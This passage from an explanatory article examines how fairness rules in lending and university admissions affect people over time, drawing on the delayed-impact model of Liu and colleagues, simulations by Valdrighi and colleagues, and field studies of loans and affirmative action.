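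The outcome curve for Black borrowers peaks at the selection rate where the marginal Black borrower has a two-thirds chance of repaying. The first bank goes beyond that rate if the marginal white borrower at that rate has a better than 83% chance of repaying, because 0.18 × 0.667 + 0.82 × 0.83 is about 0.80. The second bank goes beyond it only if that chance is better than 96%. The first bank evidently went well past the peak, since it also passed the harm threshold.

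A stricter bank also lends to fewer white borrowers, and demographic parity never raises the Black group's approval rate above the rate the bank would choose for white borrowers without a fairness rule. But a stricter bank refuses more Black applicants who would gain from a loan, and Liu and colleagues remark that fairness rules may do better for the minority group in such a setting.

### What was measured and what was assumed

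| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Each group's score distribution | Credit records, June 2003 |
| Repayment rate at each score, by group | The same people's records, December 2004 |
| Black share of customers, 18% | National population figures |
| Score changes of +75 and −150 | Chosen by Liu and colleagues |
| Bank's loss of 4 or 10 per default | Chosen by Liu and colleagues |

The results for profit maximisation follow from the chosen numbers, whatever the credit records contain. Each bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does, so by Proposition 3.1 neither bank can lower a group's average score by maximising profit.

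The result for demographic parity depends on both data and assumptions. Active harm at the first bank means that fewer than two-thirds of the Black borrowers it selected had avoided serious delinquency. That share can be calculated from the records once the selection rate is known. The two-thirds threshold follows from the assumed score changes, and would be only one-half if a default lowered a score by 75 points. The selection rate depends on the bank's assumed returns, and raising the assumed loss from 4 to 10 was enough to remove the harm.

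The simulation therefore can't establish whether demographic parity would have hurt Black borrowers at an actual American bank in 2003. It does show that the harm can occur with real score distributions, not only with invented populations. Liu has published the code as *delayedimpact*, so anyone can rerun it with other figures.

For the first bank, if demographic parity causes active harm at one population share, it also does so at every smaller share, so a finding of harm at 18% also holds at the 12% found in the credit data. There is no such guarantee for the second bank. At a 12% share, the marginal white borrower would need a better than 94% chance of repaying, instead of 96%, for that bank to go past the top of the Black group's curve.

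The measure of repayment is also a rough fit for the model. It records whether people kept all their accounts in order, while ρ is meant to represent the chance of repaying one loan. Someone who repaid a car loan but fell behind on a credit card counts as having defaulted. The Federal Reserve had another measure, limited to accounts opened in the first six months, which seems closer to ρ. If people are more likely to repay a given new loan than to keep every account in order, the simulation overstates defaults at each selection rate. But a bank that expected fewer defaults would also lend to more people, so the direction of the overall error isn't clear.

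### The same score, different repayment rates

In the model, two people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, but the Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than other borrowers with similar scores.

Responsibly's *Demo*, a tutorial for a fairness-auditing toolkit, reports how many people avoided serious delinquency near each end of the credit score scale. At a score of 98 out of 100, 98.2% of Black people and 99.0% of white people did. At a score of 2, 2.1% of Black people and 3.8% of white people did.

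The gap has more practical effect in the middle of the score range, where banks set their thresholds. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same data to model a lender that breaks even when an applicant has an 83% chance of repaying. In their model, white applicants reached that chance at a score of about 600 and Black applicants at about 655, on the usual scale from 300 to 850.

The Federal Reserve couldn't fully explain the difference. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood changed it only modestly, and loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of it. The records had no information on wealth or employment.

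For the simulation, Liu and colleagues dropped the assumption that both groups share one repayment curve and gave each group its own. Most of the theory still holds, because an outcome curve ranks people only within one group and both break-even points are chances of repaying rather than scores. But Corollary 3.5, on when equal opportunity is the safer rule, relies on a shared curve and can't be applied directly.

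The baseline also changes, because a bank that maximises profit and knows both curves will demand a higher score from Black applicants even without a fairness rule. That would be hard to defend under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids American lenders to discriminate by race. A lender restricted to a single threshold would probably set it close to 600, since most of its customers are white. It would then approve Black applicants with scores between that threshold and 655, whom the profit-maximising lender would refuse.

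### When a small weight on fairness is worse for both sides

Valdrighi and colleagues asked a different question of the same data. Suppose a lender gives fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1 and picks the thresholds that minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

On the original population, a larger weight can reduce unfairness only at some cost to the lender. But the loans then change people's scores, so the same thresholds are applied to a changed population. Could a larger weight then be better for the lender too?

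Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulations use the 2018 score changes but also subtract 50 points when a person is refused a loan. Each person's chance of repaying the next loan depends on the new score. They measure unfairness by rejection rates, in two ways. "Egalitarian" fairness minimises the gap between the groups' rejection rates, which amounts to demographic parity when the gap is zero. "Rawlsian" fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the rejection rate of whichever group is rejected more often. It never requires the lender to refuse more people in the other group.

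Their main theorem concerns Rawlsian fairness. It assumes that accepting an applicant from the disadvantaged group who is exactly at the lender's break-even point leaves the lender better placed for the next round than refusing would. Under this assumption, there is a positive threshold below which any weight λ, including zero, is too low. A larger weight would reduce the lender's later loss, the later unfairness, or both, without increasing either.

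The reasoning is easiest to follow for a lender that counts only its gains and losses on loans it makes. A loan at the break-even point earns it nothing on average today. If the borrower repays, the score rises and the next loan is profitable. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. When a default costs 5 units and a repayment earns 1, the expected later gain is

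5 × (α⁺ − 5/6)

where α⁺ is the borrower's chance of repaying after the score has risen. If 75 extra points raise the chance from 83% to 93%, the lender gains half a unit per borrower.

Neither this formula nor the unfairness measure counts the points a borrower loses by defaulting. The lender's gain is the same whether a default takes off 10 points or 500. Someone who gets a loan and defaults may be rejected next time, but without the loan the lender would have rejected them both times, so by the unfairness measure a loan can't leave anyone worse off. The theorem therefore covers the lender's gain and the groups' rejection rates, but doesn't guarantee that borrowers' scores improve.

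Egalitarian fairness needs two more conditions because it can also lead the lender to reject good applicants in the advantaged group. The lender must gain more on the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group's rejection rate must not end up lower than the advantaged group's.

### The results on the credit data

Valdrighi and colleagues drew 500,000 simulated applicants from the data, 12% of them Black, and tried 200 values of λ.

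Under Rawlsian fairness, the lender lowered the threshold for Black applicants and left the one for white applicants at about 600. Its later loss was smaller with weights up to about 0.2 than with no weight on fairness at all. The size of the effect depended on the reward for repaying:

| Points added by a repayment | Borrower's break-even point | Weights worse for both sides | Threshold for Black applicants at the top of that range |
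|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 67% | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 50% | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

When fairness was given no weight, the threshold was about 655 in each case. The thresholds are more informative than the weights, which have no natural unit because Valdrighi and colleagues rescaled both objectives before combining them.

The new borrowers may not gain even if the lender does. In the middle row, a Black applicant at 655 has an 83% chance of repaying. If the chance of repaying falls below 67% before the score reaches 580, the last people approved lose points on average.

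These results also depend on the credit scale in a way that the 2018 results don't. Liu and colleagues' calculation needs only the order of the borrowers and their chances of repaying. Here, the value of 75 extra points depends on how steeply the repayment rate rises with the score, and the Federal Reserve published ranks instead of points.

Egalitarian fairness gave the lender no such gain, and the lender's later loss was smallest when fairness had no weight. At a weight of about 0.4, egalitarian fairness raised the threshold for white applicants from 600 to 700. White applicants were 88% of the pool, and the loss of good customers among them outweighed the gain on Black applicants.

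### When borrowers' decline looks like the lender's gain

When only defaults change scores, a lender can become more accurate while its borrowers' scores fall. Whether the lender seems to gain depends on how it measures its loss. Valdrighi and colleagues compared two measures. One counted the gains and losses on loans, and the other counted mistakes, including the refusal of people who would have repaid. Both broke even at a 50% chance of repaying and led to identical decisions.

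Only the version that counted mistakes ever did better with a positive weight on fairness than with none. A small example shows why.

Suppose a default cuts a borrower's chance of repaying from 50% to 10%. If a lender refuses applicants with a 50% chance, they stay at 50%, and its next decision about them will be wrong half the time. If it lends to them, half repay and stay at 50%. The other half default and drop to 10%, so the lender refuses them next time and is wrong 10% of the time. Lending therefore lowers its average error rate on the next decision from 50% to 30%, even though no applicant has become more likely to repay.

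### Does this contradict the 2018 result?

The two studies mostly cover different parts of the outcome curve, so both results can hold for the same lender. Liu and colleagues also analysed softer versions of each rule, in which a penalty moves the bank gradually from profit maximisation to full compliance. A small penalty keeps the selection rate close to the profit-maximising one, where extra loans can still help borrowers. The active harm in the 2018 simulation occurs at full demographic parity, beyond the top of the curve.

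The new results also do not favour demographic parity over equal opportunity. The benefit to both sides appeared under Rawlsian fairness, which differs from both rules. Under egalitarian fairness, the version that leads to demographic parity, the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

The only real disagreement is over how a refusal affects the applicant. Liu and colleagues assume that it leaves the applicant's credit score unchanged, so a loan is better for the applicant than a refusal only if the chance of repaying is above 67%. Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulation subtracts 50 points for a refusal, which makes a loan better whenever the chance is above 44%. If a Black applicant has a 55% chance of repaying, the bank should therefore refuse them for their own good under the first model but accept them under the second. It isn't possible to tell from the credit records which model is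 right.

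## What selection does to people near the cut-off: evidence from credit and admissions

Credit records don't show whether an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying is better off with a loan, because they don't include what would have happened to the same person without one. Comparing borrowers with rejected applicants doesn't help much, since lenders approve the people they expect to do better. To separate the effect of a loan from the effect of this selection, researchers have used a randomised experiment, the chance assignment of applicants to loan officers, fixed score cut-offs and a sudden change in the law.

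All of these methods measure how much better or worse people do when selected than when rejected. In the version of the model where rejection harms people, this difference is Δ_p − Δ_n, the slope of the outcome curve. It doesn't show how much is due to selection helping people and how much to rejection hurting them, though some of the studies include some evidence on this.

### Second chances at a South African lender

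*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) reports an experiment with a South African company that made small, expensive loans to working people. The standard loan lasted four months at an annual rate of 200%. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income. In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches approved 1,405 first-time applicants and rejected 1,492. They judged 705 of the rejected applicants hopeless and the other 787 marginal. The officers then received instructions to approve 325 of the marginal applicants, whom a computer had chosen at random, with better odds for those with better scores.

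The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and only 53% of the 325 got a loan. Karlan and Zinman compared all 325 with the other 462, so the effect of getting a loan is roughly double the figures that follow.

Six to twelve months later, the 325 were 11 percentage points more likely to be working than the others, and 5.8 points less likely to report hunger in the household. They also seemed to earn more, and fewer of their households were below the poverty line, though both results narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They may have been more stressed. An index of all the outcomes rose by 0.07 standard deviations, a small improvement that was probably not due to chance.

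The outcome curve was still rising just past the lender's cut-off if the outcome is having a job or enough to eat, but it was about flat if the outcome is a credit score. Karlan and Zinman checked scores about one and two years after the applications and found no effect of approval among people who had a score. They could rule out an average fall of more than about 11 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because approval also made people about 7 percentage points more likely to have a score.

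Among applicants with a credit score, those with higher scores tended to do slightly worse on the index of well-being (a correlation of −0.10). If credit scores are commonly this poor a guide to well-being, a study that measures only scores could miss most of what a loan does for someone.

The lender made about $32 in profit on each extra loan, even though borrowers repaid only 71.5% of these loans in full, compared with 76.4% of its ordinary loans. It had therefore been turning away profitable customers, whereas the bank in the model always lends up to its break-even point. A fairness rule that made this lender approve more people would have raised its profits at first.

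Rejection also seems to have harmed applicants. Everyone in the experiment had a job when they applied, so at least a tenth of the rejected group must have stopped working by the time of the survey. Karlan and Zinman suggest that the loans helped people through emergencies, such as a car breaking down, that would have kept them from getting to work. Rejected applicants didn't fully replace the loans elsewhere, and the 325 took out about 28% more loans in total. Some of the rejected would have lost their jobs anyway, but the employment gap between the groups reflects a harm from refusal that a credit score doesn't measure.

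The economic gains were similar for men and women, and for poorer and richer applicants. The effect on mental health was negative for women, but according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, symptoms of depression fell among men.

### A loan that lowers the score without a default

In the 2018 model, a score falls only when the borrower defaults. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2017), in *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation*, found that taking out a loan can itself lower the score. They studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a British lender that typically lent £200 for six months and charged more than 700% a year on average.

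Within a branch, chance largely determined which officer an applicant met, and some officers approved more people than others. Liberman and his colleagues used this to estimate the effect of a loan on a typical applicant, with a score of about 540. Officers applied the lender's minimum score of 400 loosely, but people just above it were still about 18 to 27 percentage points more likely to get a loan than people just below. Comparing these two groups gives a separate estimate of a loan's effect on applicants at the cut-off.

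| Effect of taking the loan | Typical applicant | Applicant at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score in the same quarter | −4.7% | No significant change |
| Credit score a year later | −10% | About −1%, not significant |
| Applications for bank and other standard credit a year later | At least one more | No significant change |

The typical applicant's score fell before any rise in defaults. Liberman and colleagues conclude that credit bureaus treat an expensive loan as a sign of money trouble. People with scores near 400 already counted as bad risks, so the loan added no new information about them. The 2017 draft also reported some increase in defaults by typical borrowers after a year. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2021), finds no effect on later repayment, but still finds a lower score and less bank credit.

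The 2018 model assumes that Δ rises with the score, but here people with better scores lost more. If outcomes are measured by credit score, the curve would fall steeply at first and then level off, and the best selection rate would be zero. Many of the lender's ordinary customers would be what Jabbari and Wang call extractive candidates. A fairness rule that lowered the cut-off slightly would do little further harm.

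The result at the cut-off also bears on the cost of a refusal. Valdrighi and colleagues' main simulation takes 50 points off for each one. If a refusal really cost that much here, a loan must have cost about as much, because people just above and just below 400 ended up with similar scores. The study can't rule that out, since everyone in it had applied. (The estimate is also a little less secure than it looks. A standard statistical test gave a warning about the number of applicants on either side of 400, although there was no clear sign that people were manipulating their scores.)

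A loan's effect on someone's credit standing depends on who learns about it. Payday lenders in the United States, which make similar short-term loans, don't report to the major credit bureaus, and Liberman and colleagues cite an American study that found no effect on later credit scores. Loans may also harm borrowers in ways unrelated to their reputation. In *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt used data on 99% of the payday loans approved in the United Kingdom over two years and found that the loans eased cash shortages only briefly and encouraged people to borrow more.

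### The claim that admission can harm students

A student rejected by one university usually goes to another, so in admissions Δ_p − Δ_n is often the difference between the student's outcomes at two colleges. Arcidiacono and Lovenheim (2016), in *Affirmative Action and the Quality-Fit Tradeoff*, describe the choice between colleges as a balance between a college's quality and how well it suits the student. According to the mismatch hypothesis, students who get into a selective college through racial preferences would do better at a less selective one, among classmates with similar preparation. The outcome curve would then have a negative slope for the last students admitted.

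Richard Sander, a law professor, made the best-known version of this argument in 2004. *Mismatch and Bar Passage*, which defends it, attributes Black law students' lower grades to the admissions preferences that placed them in more selective schools. Without preferences, it argues, their grades would be close to white students', and the gap in results on the bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise, would narrow substantially. Sander's simulations suggested that ending preferences would probably increase the number of Black lawyers.

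Rothstein and Yoon (2006), in *Mismatch in Law School*, tested the claim in two ways on the same data. One was to compare students of the same race and similar credentials at more and less selective schools. Those at the more selective schools ranked lower in their class, but they were more likely to graduate, equally likely to pass the bar exam, and better paid. This comparison probably makes selective schools look better than they are, because they may pick students with strengths that don't appear in the data.

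Rothstein and Yoon also compared Black and white students with similar credentials, since the Black students typically attended much more selective schools. This comparison probably errs in the opposite direction. Black graduates got better jobs, but Black students were less likely to graduate or pass the bar exam. That shortfall appeared only among the fifth of all students with the weakest credentials, a group that included three-quarters of the Black students. Rothstein and Yoon couldn't tell whether mismatch was the cause, because law schools rarely admitted white applicants with such weak credentials, and those they did admit may have been unusually promising in other ways.

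Sander later reworked the analyses in two papers by other critics and found more signs of mismatch. Bjerk (2019) reviewed that exchange and thought both sides had claimed too much, because the evidence for or against mismatch in these data is "simply quite weak".

In *Does Affirmative Action Lead to Mismatch?*, Arcidiacono, Aucejo and colleagues argue that a student would accept an offer that makes them worse off only if the university knows something about the student's prospects there that the student doesn't. They found that Duke University had private information that predicted its students' grades. That makes harm possible, but it doesn't show that any student was harmed.

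### California's ban on racial preferences

Proposition 209 ended affirmative action at California's public universities in 1998. Before the ban, Berkeley, the University of California's most selective campus, admitted many Black and Hispanic applicants with grades and test scores for which it would have rejected a white or Asian applicant. In one year, most applicants needed at least 7,150 points on an index of grades and test scores to be guaranteed a place, but under-represented minorities needed only 6,500.

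In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, Bleemer (2021) followed everyone who applied to the University of California as a first-year student from 1994 to 2002, wherever they ended up studying. He compared the change in outcomes for minority applicants, nearly all Black or Hispanic, with the change for white and Asian applicants with similar records. If the mismatch hypothesis were right, the minority applicants should have done better after the ban on affirmative action, when they moved to less selective colleges.

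They generally did worse. Among the quarter with the lowest index scores, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Across all minority applicants, the share with a science or engineering degree fell by 1 point and the share with a graduate degree by 1.3 points. Average wages from age 24 to 34 fell by about 5%. These averages include many people whose choice of college didn't change, so the effect on those who moved was probably larger.

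The fall in wages came from Hispanic applicants. Black applicants lost at least as much in college quality and had similar losses in education, but Bleemer found no evidence that their wages fell. There were far fewer Black applicants, so Bleemer could have missed a moderate effect.

Rejection seems to have harmed white and Asian applicants little. In 1996 and 1997, Berkeley admitted nearly all of those above its index threshold and about half of those slightly below. Applicants just above and just below the threshold ended up with similar degrees and earnings, because those who were rejected went to other good universities. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out some benefit from admission. But if it is roughly right, the minority applicants who lost places after the ban would have benefited more from them than the white and Asian applicants who took their place.

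The wage result is the least secure of Bleemer's findings. Minority applicants' wages were already falling relative to others' before the ban. To account for this, he ranked each person against other college-educated Californians of the same ethnicity, and still found a drop of about one percentile. Minority applicants' earnings in their early thirties also fell by $2,400 a year, when the change in colleges would predict a fall of $400 to $900. Bleemer takes this to mean that these students gained more than most from selective colleges, but a sceptic could reply that something else was also lowering their wages.

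By contrast, *Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. It attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses, with the largest matching effects among the least prepared students. Bleemer responds that the study's data recorded test scores and grades only coarsely, and that the ban's apparent effect on graduation disappeared when he used exact figures.

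In The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data*, Sander objects that the share of minority students' degrees at the university that were in science and engineering rose by nearly a third. That may still be consistent with Bleemer's finding, which also counts applicants who went elsewhere. Sander's complaint about replication is harder to answer. Bleemer worked for the university as a researcher and used confidential records, so most other academics can't check his results.

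### Why a lower cut-off may have a different effect

A study at today's cut-off measures the slope of the outcome curve only at that point, but a fairness rule can move the selection rate far enough along the curve for the slope to change. At the invented bank from the start, a perfect experiment on the people just below the cut-off would find that a loan raises their scores by 7.5 points on average. It would not show that the next people down, who also get loans under demographic parity, lose 82.5 points on average.

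The South African experiment has the same limit. The lender normally approved about 48% of new applicants. If its officers had reconsidered all 787 marginal cases and approved 53% of them, the rate would have risen to about 63%. To raise it further, the lender would have had to approve people its officers had turned down twice, and eventually the 705 applicants it considered hopeless, none of whom had any chance of a loan in the experiment.

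The experiment also does not resolve the disagreement over the applicant with a 55% chance of repaying. The extra borrowers repaid 71.5% of their loans in full, which is above the borrower's break-even point in both Liu and colleagues' model (67%) and Valdrighi and colleagues' model (44%). A benefit to these borrowers is therefore consistent with either model.

A large change in who is selected can also change the effect of being selected. British borrowers' credit scores fell because of what their loans suggested about the people who take such loans. If a rule brought in many borrowers of a different kind, credit bureaus might interpret the same loan differently. An estimate for one group may also not apply to another, as Bleemer's contrasting results for Hispanic applicants and for white and Asian applicants at Berkeley suggest.

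His study of the ban is closer to the evidence needed to judge a fairness rule because it covers a large policy change instead of a single cut-off, although the change removed preferences rather than introducing them. The applicants with the lowest index scores lost the most when preferences ended. This is reassuring about the range of students the university had been admitting, but the study provides no evidence about students below that range.

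### The risk of selecting too many

The evidence on lending doesn't rule out harm from approving too many applicants. The South African borrowers benefited on average even though more than a quarter of the extra loans weren't repaid in full, so a fairly high default rate doesn't by itself mean a lender has passed the harm threshold. But those loans were for about $127. Defaulting on a car loan or a mortgage would presumably do far more damage, and none of these studies tested an ordinary bank loan. The British results suggest that the cost of the credit and the way bureaus record it may matter as much as the selection rate.

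In admissions, the risk looks smaller for students choosing between universities, and the strongest evidence, Bleemer's study, points against mismatch. The case for mismatch is stronger for the least prepared students, particularly in law, where graduates who can't pass the bar exam can't practise. Even the empirical tests that favour selective law schools don't settle how the least prepared students fare.

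The risk also depends on how many institutions adopt the rule. If one law school admits more students from a disadvantaged group, most of the additional students would probably have gone to another law school, but if every law school does so, some would not otherwise have studied law. Rothstein and Yoon treat this as a separate question from mismatch, and they can't answer it because their data don't show what the students would have done instead. Only a little over half of the entrants in the bottom tenth by credentials passed the bar exam within five and a half years. For the rest, the choice may have been more like a borrower's choice of whether to take on a costly commitment that might fail.

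## When scores are wrong or outcomes are missing

Lenders work from scores that may be wrong and from repayment records that cover only the people who got loans. Liu and colleagues found that when group A's scores are systematically too low, a fairness rule helps in a wider range of settings. Random error can narrow that range. Missing repayment records also make equal opportunity hard to check.

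### Scores that are too low

Suppose the bank's scores for group A are lower than they should be, while group B's are correct. The bank will then select fewer members of group A than it would with true scores, under both profit maximisation and demographic parity (Proposition 4.1 in the 2018 paper). At any given selection rate, the next applicant from group A seems less likely to repay than they really are, so the bank stops selecting from the group sooner.

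In the invented example, suppose the bank records every group A score one step too low. It sees 660 for people who should have 740, 580 for those who should have 660, and 500 for everyone else in the group. Group A makes up 15% of the customers.

| Policy | Rate for A, true scores | Change in A's average | Rate for A, low scores | Change in A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 10% | +5.25 | 0% | 0 |
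| Equal opportunity | 40% | +7.5 | 40% | +7.5 |
| Demographic parity | 60% | −9 | 40% | +7.5 |

With no fairness rule, the bank now lends to nobody in group A, because even the best applicants seem to have only a 70% chance of repaying. Under demographic parity, it stops at 40% because all the remaining applicants seem to have only a 10% chance of repaying. That avoids the 20 loans that did the harm before. (With so few possible scores, the rate can also stay the same. If group A made up 10% of the customers, the bank would still lend to 60% of the group under demographic parity.)

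Up to a selection rate of 40%, group A's outcome curve is unchanged, because the bank still ranks those people correctly and they repay as often as before. Past 40% the curve falls faster, because the bank now sees a score of 500 for both the 580s and the 500s and can't lend to the 580s first. The profit-maximising selection rate drops from 10% to zero, and the group's gain at that rate drops from 5.25 to zero. The curve now falls back to the profit-maximising gain at a selection rate of 46.7% instead of 42.7%. A fairness rule therefore beats profit maximisation at any rate between zero and 46.7%, where previously the range was 10% to 42.7%.

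Liu and colleagues conclude that the possibility of such errors should count in arguments for fairness rules. That is reasonable, but much of the rules' advantage arises because the errors make profit maximisation worse for group A. If group A made up 25% of the customers, the low scores would cut its selection rate from 40% to 10% under either rule. The rules' advantage over profit maximisation would grow from 2.25 points to 5.25, but group A's gain would shrink from 7.5 points to 5.25. Group B would also be worse off, with its selection rate falling from 40% to 10% under demographic parity and from 60% to about 25% under equal opportunity. Correcting the scores would be better for both groups.

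For equal opportunity, the proposition adds a condition that the bank's estimate of group A's true positive rate must be below the real one. The example meets this condition at every cut-off above the lowest score, but the condition doesn't seem to be enough. The low scores also reduce the number of people the bank expects to repay, from 40 per hundred to 22. The bank believes that lending to 40% of the group reaches 16 of those 22, or 73%, when it really reaches 75% of the people who would repay. If group A makes up less than about 5% of the customers, the cheapest way for the bank to close this imaginary gap with group B is to make five more loans per hundred members, all to people with a recorded score of 500. This raises the selection rate to 45% and cuts the group's gain from 7.5 points to 1.9. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, use a more general model of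 measurement error and also prove that such error can lower the disadvantaged group's threshold under either rule.

### Scores that are noisy

Blattner and Nelson argue that the main problem with American credit scores for minority borrowers is that they are noisy, not that they are too low on average. Their measure of accuracy depends on how well a score ranks people. Lowering every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change the ranking within that group, so such an error can't explain much of the accuracy gap they found. Their simulations also show that noise alone can cause people with the same score to default at different rates depending on their group, which researchers often take as a sign of bias.

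Scores that are too low lead a lender to refuse good applicants, while noisy scores lead it both to refuse good applicants and to approve bad ones. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, 9.7% of the minority applicants whom lenders refused were good enough to approve, compared with 3.2% of other refused applicants. Among those approved, 14.1% of minority applicants fell below the lender's standard, compared with 2.7% of others. Making scores as precise for minority applicants as for others would cut these minority error rates to 6.0% and 5.1%. It would also raise the minority approval rate from 37.4% to 45.4%, closing about half of the gap in approval rates.

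Noise can do more damage to the outcome curve, because even at low selection rates the bank may no longer lend first to the people most likely to repay. In the earlier case, where the bank can't tell group A's 660s from its 580s, a loan to someone in that pool now lowers their score by 28.5 points on average. The curve peaks at a selection rate of 10%, which is the profit-maximising rate, and the harm threshold falls from 49.1% to 28.4%. No selection rate can improve on profit maximisation, so neither rule can help. If more than two-thirds of the pool would repay, loans to the pool still raise scores on average.

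A low approval rate for group A could come from scores that are too low or from scores that are noisy but right on average, and the two problems need different responses. The bank could tell them apart by tracking repayments. If the scores are too low and the bank lends to 40% of group A, it expects 16 of every 40 borrowers to repay, and 30 do. If the scores are only noisy, repayments roughly match its forecasts. But a profit-maximising bank with the low scores lends to nobody in group A, so it never discovers its mistake. A fairness rule that made it lend to some of the group would at least produce the evidence needed to correct the scores.

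### Repayment records that are wrong

The bank may also have the wrong outcomes on file. Liao and Naghizadeh studied two such errors, which affect the rules differently.

If past decision-makers recorded some successful members of the disadvantaged group as failures, both rules remain satisfied. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes to compare groups, and the error cancels out in the true positive rate, which equal opportunity compares. If a bank mistakes a fifth of group A's repayments for defaults, it counts 24 approved applicants among 32 repayers instead of 30 among 40, and the rate is 75% either way.

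The bank still becomes too strict. Liao and Naghizadeh tested this on the Federal Reserve's credit data by lowering Black borrowers' recorded repayment rates. They assumed the bank loses 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Even at fairly low error rates, the profit-maximising bank excluded Black applicants entirely. Both fairness rules prevented this exclusion, and thresholds rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity.

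The other error records some of the advantaged group's failures as successes. Demographic parity again holds, but equal opportunity generally doesn't. Suppose the bank mistakes a quarter of group B's defaults for repayments. It then believes that 79% of group B would repay, when only 72% would. It also believes that its loans reach 70% of group B's repayers, when they reach 75% of the people who would actually repay. To match the 70% figure, it lends to only 37% of group A. The bank's records show equal true positive rates, but group A's real rate is almost 5 points lower than group B's.

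Liao and Naghizadeh found the same pattern in census records used to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They relabelled some low-earning men as high earners and measured the resulting gaps between men and women. In a linear fit against the error rate, the gap in true positive rates had a slope of 0.54, while the gap in selection rates had a slope of 0.001. In a German credit dataset, the same kind of error barely affected equal opportunity, partly because the true positive rates were already close to 1.

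### Repayment seen only for borrowers

Even with perfect records, a bank can't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid. For example, a bank might lend to 40 people in group A, of whom 30 repay, and refuse 10 others who would also have repaid. Its true positive rate is 30 out of the 40 people who would repay, but the bank can't calculate this because it doesn't know about the 10 it refused.

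Researchers call outcomes that appear only after a positive decision "selective labels". Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that a lender that audits only its borrowers will always find perfect equal opportunity. Everyone who repaid a loan had been approved for it, so the true positive rate among borrowers is 100% in both groups. In the original example, the profit-maximising bank would pass this audit even though its actual true positive rates are 22.5% and 75%.

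Refused applicants' records on other loans can sometimes stand in for the missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson tracked applicants' car loans, credit cards and home-equity loans for two years after a mortgage application. About 36% of refused applicants fell at least 90 days behind on some credit product, compared with 9.5% of those approved. This is a rough substitute for mortgage outcomes, since only 42% of approved applicants who fell that far behind on another loan did the same on their mortgage.

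Without a substitute, the lender has to predict who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in these predictions distort the measured gap between groups. For each group, let r be the fraction refused and ε the average amount by which the model overstates repayment among them. If the quantity of interest is the share of each group who would repay, the error simply adds to the true gap:

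observed gap = true gap + (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

For equal opportunity, the error multiplies each group's rate instead. Let φ be the fraction of the group that the lender counts as repayers, including the predicted ones. Then

observed true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − rε/φ)

and the observed gap is the difference between the two groups' results. Suppose the model predicts that five of the 60 refused people in group A would repay, when the real number is 10. The lender then counts 30 repayers reached out of 35 and reports a true positive rate of 86% instead of 75%. A model that underrates the people a lender refuses therefore makes its refusals look more justified.

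The same average error also distorts group A's rate more, because the bank refuses more of that group and fewer of its members repay. With selection rates of 40% for group A and 60% for group B, a small ε causes almost three times as much proportional distortion in group A's rate as in group B's.

### Lending in order to learn

To keep the true gap within a chosen limit, Valdrighi and colleagues hold both the observed gap and the prediction error to about half that limit, or less for equal opportunity. The error among refused applicants is unknown, so they estimate it from people the lender accepted in earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. The estimate works only if everyone who might be refused had some chance of acceptance before.

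The SELLF algorithm learns a lending policy by trial and error. One penalty applies when the observed gap is too large, and another applies when the applicants it refuses differ too much from those it has accepted. The second penalty favors approving some risky applicants so that lenders can observe whether they repay.

SELLF was tested in a simulation based on the American credit data, with a target gap of 0.05 in true positive rates. Three methods that measured fairness only on accepted applicants left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, no better overall than the 0.38 gap for a lender with no fairness rule. SELLF kept the gap to 0.05 or less, about as well as a method given every applicant's true outcome. But lenders made less money with SELLF. Each started with 1,000 units, and the average over the run was about 1,246 with SELLF, compared with 1,625 with no rule.

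A version that always refused the least promising applicants also stayed within the target, so the method seems to work even when its main assumption is violated to some extent. SELLF did worse in a simulation of Brazilian school admissions, where the aim was to equalise the groups' chances of passing an exam. The gap was 0.12, the same as for the method with access to every outcome.

Gathering the extra information may also harm borrowers, because a loan to someone who is unlikely to repay lowers that person's score on average, even if the result is useful to the lender.

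### Checking the rule and checking the harm

Demographic parity is easier to verify than equal opportunity, and Valdrighi and colleagues left it out of their study because it needs no repayment data. Equal opportunity is more misleading when outcomes are missing or when the records make group B look better than it is, since a lender can then report equal rates even though the actual rates differ.

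Score errors can cause a bank to violate either rule if they affect the data used to set the thresholds but not the later applicants. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated this by lowering the recorded scores of successful people in the disadvantaged group. Neither rule held when the bank applied its thresholds to correct scores, and equal opportunity was more sensitive to the errors. An auditor would notice from the approval counts that demographic parity had failed, but would need the refused applicants' outcomes to measure how far equal opportunity had failed.

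With noisy scores, the bank can meet demographic parity exactly while many of its new borrowers default, so a correct count of approvals doesn't rule out harm. A regulator can detect that harm from the borrowers' records. If refusals don't change scores and the 2018 score changes are right, a group's average score falls exactly when fewer than two-thirds of its borrowers repay, and the lender knows the repayment rate once the loans fall due. The harm from lending too little is harder to detect because nobody observes whether the people refused would have repaid.

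## What happens when decisions are repeated

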